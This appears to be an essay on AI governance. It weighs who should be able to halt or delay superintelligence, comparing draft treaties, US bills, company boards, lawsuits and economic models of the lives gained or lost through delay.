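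The halt would last indefinitely. Possible conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and an established consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Here too, "consensus" has no numerical threshold. In practice, the halt would end when the American and Chinese governments agreed to end it.

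Finke studied eight earlier arms-control and environmental agreements and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Finke recommends a five-year halt, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. The two plans have different defaults:

| | Draft treaty | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Initial length of the halt | Unlimited | Five years |
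| If members can't agree on how to lift it | It continues | They extend it for two years or end it |
| Notice before leaving | 12 months | Four months |

If extending Finke's halt required every member's consent, a single country could end it by refusing. Under the draft treaty, by contrast, either the United States or China alone could prolong the halt by refusing to let it end.

The rules on leaving also differ in purpose. Finke chose four months because that is roughly the fastest a frontier data centre has been built, so members could respond before an outsider caught up. Under the draft treaty, a departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips before it left, and other members could still sabotage or attack its facilities if it tried to build superintelligence. A small country might comply, but it is much harder to imagine the United States or China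 giving up its chips after deciding that its supreme interests required it to leave.

### Who can say no in late 2026

As of early December 2026, Congress had three main bills before it that would let the government block dangerous models. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department.

| Bill | Who would test models | Main power over developers |
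|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | To block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | To refuse the approval that every advanced model would need before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | To enforce safety standards, block releases and limit how fast capabilities grow |

If the regulator does nothing, a model stays unreleased under the MONITOR Act, but a company can go ahead under the FRONTIER Act. This difference may matter more than any voting threshold, because a regulator can be slow, short of staff or afraid of being sued. Timing is a weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, but most of the Act's other measures would take 18 months to start.

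The three bills would leave decisions about individual models to officials under a president, not to a vote, so one administration could approve what another would have blocked. To pass a law against an approval, Congress would probably need 60 senators, or 67 if the president vetoed that law. States could still protect themselves with stronger laws, which none of the bills would override.

A new federal power can also leave fewer people able to block a model. Anthropic circulated a draft bill, which leaked in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*, the bill would apply only where at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake, and would effectively make the Commerce Department the only agency able to stop a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that this could make dangerous releases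 legally harder to prevent.

Outside assessors can publish what they find but can't veto a model's release. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations that let it redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Published findings may embarrass a company into stopping a release, and they give directors and regulators evidence they would otherwise lack.

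Inside AI companies, voting rules mostly determine who sits on the board. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and help choose its directors. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned for the trustees eventually to elect a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and the required share would rise as those powers grew. The supermajority requirement entrenches the trustees' power to appoint directors but doesn't give them a vote on each model.

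OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors and has something close to a veto. Delaware's attorney general said in October 2025 that the foundation's safety committee, which then had four members, would have the power to halt releases. Such a formal power may be hard to use against the wishes of staff and investors. In November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days.

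A court could also order a halt without any vote in a legislature. Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco in November 2026 to block further development of the most advanced models. The nonprofits rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders. The default favours the companies here too, because they can keep building during the case unless a judge orders them to stop. Even if the nonprofits won, other developers could continue.

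### Those outside the rule

A law, treaty or court order restrains only the people it covers. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Both estimates would be the same even if Congress voted unanimously to stop.

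A rule that covers only some developers can still reduce the danger. Suppose ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 65%, and a rule that stops nine of them cuts it to 10% if the tenth doesn't become more reckless. But if the tenth is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, the rule only delays it.

Some people want a global prohibition on advanced AI, while others think it impossible. Altman and two colleagues argued in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They cited its enormous benefits, the falling cost of building it and the growing number of developers. They preferred an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems and restrict their use.

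OpenAI also wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the bounds for AI systems, while admitting that it didn't know how to design such a process. This is hard to reconcile with its view that choosing not to build superintelligence is impractical, because people who can set the bounds might decide against building it at all.

The objection about surveillance is weaker now than it may become. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could watch large data centres and chip factories instead of everyone's computers. But if the calculations needed keep falling threefold each year, in five years about four chips could do work that takes 1,000 today. Scher and colleagues accept that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would certainly be undesirable, so they also want to restrict research, which would require governments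 to control what some scientists may study.

Critics also fear that a body able to stop AI everywhere could become tyrannical. The danger is serious, because a permanent worldwide tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence is the greater threat to freedom, since it might give unrivalled power to the one to ten people who controlled it. Their reply is persuasive if superintelligence is close, but less so if it is decades away, because the world would then live with the monitoring for decades before the threat was near.

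Enforcement may be the hardest problem. Browne thinks all governments should in principle be able to agree on a prohibition, since none has an interest in a technology that nobody can control. But a government that believed it could control superintelligence might see the prohibition as a trick to keep it behind. The draft treaty allows military strikes as a last resort, but a strike on a nuclear-armed country could start the kind of war the treaty is meant to avoid. Countries without nuclear weapons would have much more reason to obey, so a veto that formally applied to every country might in practice bind only them.

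## What would be lost if a minority could block AI?

A minority that can block AI can also block the good it would do. The largest hopes are for medicine. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, lost his father to a disease that became curable a few years later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. Little would be lost to a veto if those cures never came, or if they came from systems the veto didn't cover.

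### Which benefits need more capable AI?

The benefits researchers have measured so far are much smaller than those Amodei predicts, and many come from systems that do only one job. In the MASAI trial, which involved more than 100,000 Swedish women, radiologists using AI found 29% more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76 without it, according to results published in 2026. In February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model alongside its physics-based one. It reported improvements of up to 20% on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

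A vote to stop developing more powerful general models would not switch off either system. It would partly affect Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which runs on general language models. In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method mathematicians had relied on since 1969. It could keep working with today's models after a halt, but any discoveries that need better models would be lost.

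Curing most diseases or stopping ageing would probably take much more capable AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doubts that systems just short of that level would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then reach patients worldwide. The benefits most at risk from a veto are therefore also the most speculative.

### A break-even point for a five-year delay

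About 170,000 people die every day, by Bostrom's figure, or 62 million a year. If a vote delays superintelligence by five years, 310 million people will die in the meantime. That equals 3.8% of the 2024 world population, which was 8.2 billion according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024).

Let *s* be the share of these deaths that AI would have prevented. The delay saves more lives than it costs if

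reduction in extinction risk > 3.8 percentage points × *s*

The delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 3.8 percentage points if AI would have prevented every death, or by more than 0.38 points if it would have prevented one death in ten. A delay that cut the risk from 10% to 5% would save 410 million lives on average, so it would be worthwhile in both cases. Statistics Times' *World population* and *World death and birth rate* (2026) give slightly higher figures for 2026, 8.3 billion people and 63.6 million deaths, which also result in 3.8 points.

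The share *s* should be the share of deaths AI would eventually prevent, which could be large even if AI saved few people in its first five years. New treatments spread slowly, but a delay pushes back the whole rollout, including the later years when the treatments reach nearly everyone.

Whether five years can reduce the risk enough depends on how fast safety research progresses. The last two columns show how high the initial risk must be for the delay to save lives overall if research removes a fixed percentage of the remaining risk each year.

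| Risk removed each year | Risk removed in five years | Starting risk needed if AI prevents all deaths | If it prevents one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 77% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 41% | 9.2% | 0.9% |
| 50% | 97% | 3.9% | 0.4% |

If the delay doesn't lower the risk at all, it leads to the loss of 31 million lives when *s* is one-tenth and 310 million when *s* is one. The delay could even raise the risk. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, AI's abilities could jump suddenly when it ends, which would be more dangerous than steady progress.

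### Life-years and future generations

Counting years of life instead of lives can lower the break-even point, because many of the people who die in the next five years will be old. If AI would have given each person who dies in that time ten more years, and extinction would take 40 years from the average person, the break-even point would be less than one percentage point. But if AI would let everyone live for centuries, an old person who just missed it would lose about as much as a young one, and the break-even point would again be close to 3.8 percentage points.

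People who survive a delay also lose something by waiting. Suppose AI would make life twice as good without making it longer. Someone with 40 years left could then have the equivalent of 80 ordinary years, and a five-year delay would reduce that to 75. Even if the delay eliminated the risk of extinction, it would be worthwhile for them only if that risk had been above 6.25%.

Counting future generations greatly strengthens the case for delay, because extinction would prevent them from existing. If ten times as many people as are now alive would be born as long as humanity survives, and their lives count equally, the break-even point falls from 3.8 points to about 0.34. People who care only about those already alive can therefore reasonably reject a delay that seems obviously right to people who also count future generations.

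### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom deliberately takes the first of these views and considers only people who are already alive. He compares superintelligence to surgery for a fatal heart condition, which could kill the patient or add many years to their life. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If all goes well, their death rate would fall to that of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, giving them about 1,400 years on average.

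If the only choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it, launching at an extinction risk of *x* gives more expected years when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97.1%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit is 33.3%.

Few people want to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. His formula implies that waiting is worthwhile only if the starting risk is above

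(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, this is about 19%. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a best delay of eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for one of 50%.

When progress is slower, small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. At a starting risk of 50%, with safety work removing 1% a year, Bostrom's model favours launching at once. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, it favours waiting 29 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, it again favours launching at once.

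Assuming a constant death rate of 1 in 40 a year overstates the harm of short delays. That rate gives the right average life expectancy, but it implies 205 million deaths a year in a world of 8.2 billion, more than three times the real number. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, using the real death rate lowers the minimum starting risk that justifies at least a short wait from about 19% to 6%.

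The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it, because they can then test the system itself. In many of his scenarios, it is best to pause for months or a few years at that point, and in some it is best to go faster beforehand. An early veto could therefore use up people's patience for delay when delay would achieve least.

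### Whose gamble is it?

Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want superintelligence early. They have less to lose if it goes badly, and many can't wait until the risk is lower. A blocking minority of healthy people in rich countries could therefore do the most harm to people who are worse off.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström strongly objects that Bostrom's approach leaves out future generations and most of what living people care about. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom says that his analysis is incomplete and doesn't by itself support any policy, but Häggström thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this part first.

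Häggström also objects that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, and asks instead for a "solid majority" of the world's population. This is much more reasonable than giving a veto to anyone at risk, but he doesn't say how large the majority should be or what people waiting for treatment should do if the vote falls short.

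### Growth against extinction

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows that longer lives are a much better reason to accept risk than higher incomes are. In its first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about six times a year's consumption. A 1% chance of death is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, so the growth is worth the risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, it is equivalent to losing 12%, and people should stop using the AI at once.

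As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more. How long they should continue with AI depends on how quickly this happens. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting about a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under a more cautious assumption that economists often use, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have faced a 4% total risk of extinction.

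In his second model, people take the whole risk at once, and AI raises yearly growth from 2% to 10%. The table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, and γ = 1.01 is almost the same as the doubling assumption.

| γ | Faster growth only | Faster growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
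| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% when γ is 2, because well-being in the model has an upper limit. Halving the death rate has a much larger effect, since it raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra income does. A minority that blocks AI therefore does much more harm if AI would have cured diseases than if it would mainly have made people richer.

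Jones treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people disagree. His models also leave out the option of waiting while AI becomes safer. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* to include pauses, and a 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing can be the best choice for some parameter values.

### Slow adoption

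Sometimes the best policy is to let AI into some parts of the economy before others. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to be harmful. If it does, some industries that have adopted it can't stop using it. In their example, the initial chance that the technology is harmful is 20%, half of the industries would be unable to stop using it, and the damage would be one to five times what an industry produces.

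If there is going to be a disaster, it arrives after 20 years on average, so each year without one slightly lowers the chance that one is still to come. After 20 such years, it falls from 20% to about 8%. The best policy is to start with the industries where the possible damage is smallest and add others as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology adds 0.6 percentage points to yearly growth.

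If the technology adds 1.8 points to growth, full adoption should take nearly 60 years. In this model, a more powerful technology should be adopted more slowly because it also does more damage, and because a short delay matters less when growth will continue for a long time. When the possible damage is small compared with output, faster growth favours faster adoption instead.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. If people learn mostly by using it, they would learn less from a slow start, although trials in a few industries might help. The disaster in the model is also a loss of output, not extinction, so the 40 years can't be used to decide how long to delay superintelligence. The model supports limits that vary between industries, whereas a veto over the whole technology would block the safest uses along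 with the most dangerous.

### When a delay becomes permanent

Jones's results for future generations show why it matters whether a block on AI is permanent. Suppose AI would bring infinite consumption, γ is 2, and people give the distant future much more weight. The highest acceptable risk is then 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but 91% if it halves the death rate, because every later generation benefits. These figures compare using AI with never using it, so they are a strong argument against a permanent ban but a very weak one against a five-year delay, which would deprive later generations of almost nothing.

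A supermajority rule doesn't distinguish between a delay and a permanent ban. If 34 of 100 members can block superintelligence this year, they can do it again next year, without ever voting for a permanent ban. Suppose supporters have a 10% chance each year of winning over enough of the members blocking it. The wait then averages about ten years, and there is a 35% chance that it lasts longer. To break even, a ten-year delay has to cut the risk of extinction by 7.6 × *s* percentage points.

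Bostrom describes how a temporary pause could become permanent. When the launch date arrives, people may lose their nerve and postpone the launch, then do the same at the next date. Officials who are neither old nor sick may always prefer to wait a few more decades. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but a permanent pause is more likely if a single international body controls the decision.

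Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040. If superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, this is another ten-year delay. Assuming AI would prevent every death, the delay needs the same 7.6 points. It would lose far less than a permanent ban if people can keep to the date.

### What one company's delay costs

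The calculations so far assume that everyone stops. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a pause in part of its own work, postponing pretraining (the first and usually largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the company wanted better security and alignment and that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

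The effect on AI progress is probably much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites the AI Futures Project's median estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. If the benefits are also postponed by two to three days, and AI would have prevented every death, then 340,000 to 510,000 more people die. To be worthwhile, the delay then has to cut the risk of extinction by only about 0.005 percentage points, which six weeks of security work might plausibly do.

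Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei has said that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would add less time than that.

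### Does caution hand the lead to the careless?

If only careful developers stop, the others may build superintelligence first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives this as one reason he thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The 1,386 AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) likewise say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

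Suppose a careful company would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if it launched superintelligence now, while its careless rival would have a 20% chance. If the careful company pauses, it can cut its risk to 2%, but it may lose the lead. If the probability of losing the lead is *q*, the overall risk is 2% + 18% × *q*. The pause makes everyone safer if *q* is below one-sixth. If the pause would cut the company's risk only to 4%, *q* has to be below one-sixteenth.

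A short pause by a company that is well ahead can be safer than racing or stopping for good. Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so they could not safely pause for five years on their own.

The argument is easy to abuse, because every developer can regard itself as the careful one. If two companies each believe that the other is four times as dangerous, both will race, and at least one of them is wrong. A leader can also make its rivals go faster. Amodei accepts this, but argues that a leader can also pull others towards safer practices, for example when job candidates tell a rival that they turned it down over safety.

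Lifland draws a different conclusion from the small American lead. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It should resume only if the talks fail and China seems determined to race, and then as slowly as it can without falling behind. This answers much of the displacement objection, since a pause that ends when talks fail puts only a few months of the lead at risk. But someone has to judge when the talks have failed, and people who never wanted a pause will declare failure early.

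The risk that a foreign rival will displace a country that halts AI doesn't depend on how many votes the halt received. It is therefore more a reason to coordinate with other countries, or to keep a pause short, than a reason to prefer a simple majority.

### Selling consent

Some opponents may use a veto to demand payment, like the hold-outs that Buchanan and Tullock expected under unanimity. Suppose a new AI system would benefit 60 members of an assembly by 10 units each, while the other 40 would lose one unit each. Under a two-thirds rule, the supporters need the votes of any seven opponents, and competition among the 40 should keep the price of a vote close to one unit. Under unanimity, if the first 39 settle for one unit each, the last can demand up to 561 of the 600 units the supporters stand to gain.

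Supporters pay less under the lower threshold, but 33 opponents bear a loss without compensation. Compensation is fair when people bear a loss that others don't, as workers might if AI took their jobs, but it is much harder to defend when it goes to whoever happens to hold a decisive vote.

Letting members sell their votes is dangerous when the risk is catastrophic. Seven members who sincerely believe that AI could kill everyone might still sell, and everyone would face the same risk as before. It would be better if they could bargain only for safeguards. If they held out for an independent test that cut the risk of extinction from 10% to 6%, they would save 328 million lives on average, and the test would also protect the people who paid for it.

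Hold-outs would also have a lot of power in an international agreement. Under the draft treaty, China could refuse to lift the halt until the United States relaxed its controls on chip exports, and the United States could make its own demands. If safe superintelligence would save most of the 170,000 people who die each day, threatening to stall for even a few weeks would be very effective. But a government that stalls also keeps the cures from its own citizens, which should limit how long it is willing to wait.

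### Making a block less costly

A narrow block preserves more of AI's benefits. Scher and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances while keeping access to current, safe AI applications. If existing and narrow systems could deliver 90% of the medical benefits, a five-year halt on everything more powerful would need to cut the risk of extinction by only 0.38 percentage points to be justified, instead of 3.8.

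Acemoglu and Lensman propose a "regulatory sandbox", in which industries where AI could do little damage may use it freely and the others must wait until a set date. They prove that when companies ignore part of the harm they cause, some version of this is always better than no regulation. The sandbox suits dangers that depend on how people use AI, such as disinformation. It would help much less with a system that might escape human control, because a hospital's copy could be as dangerous as an army's.

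A time limit caps the number of deaths a minority can cause by blocking AI. If a block ends after two years unless a majority renews it, a minority acting alone can cause at most 124 million deaths, or one-tenth of that if AI would prevent one death in ten. But a fixed date can arrive before the AI is safe. In another of Bostrom's models, developers keep testing the system as they make it safer, launch early if it keeps passing, and wait longer if it fails. This does better than a fixed delay, though the tests in his model can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one.

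Exemptions can protect urgent uses such as medical research, but they can also undermine the block. Bostrom warns that an exemption for national security could move AI work from companies to the military, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight. A medical exemption is also risky, because a model that can design a drug may be able to design a poison. It would be safer to exempt systems because they lack dangerous capabilities than because of the purpose their developers state.
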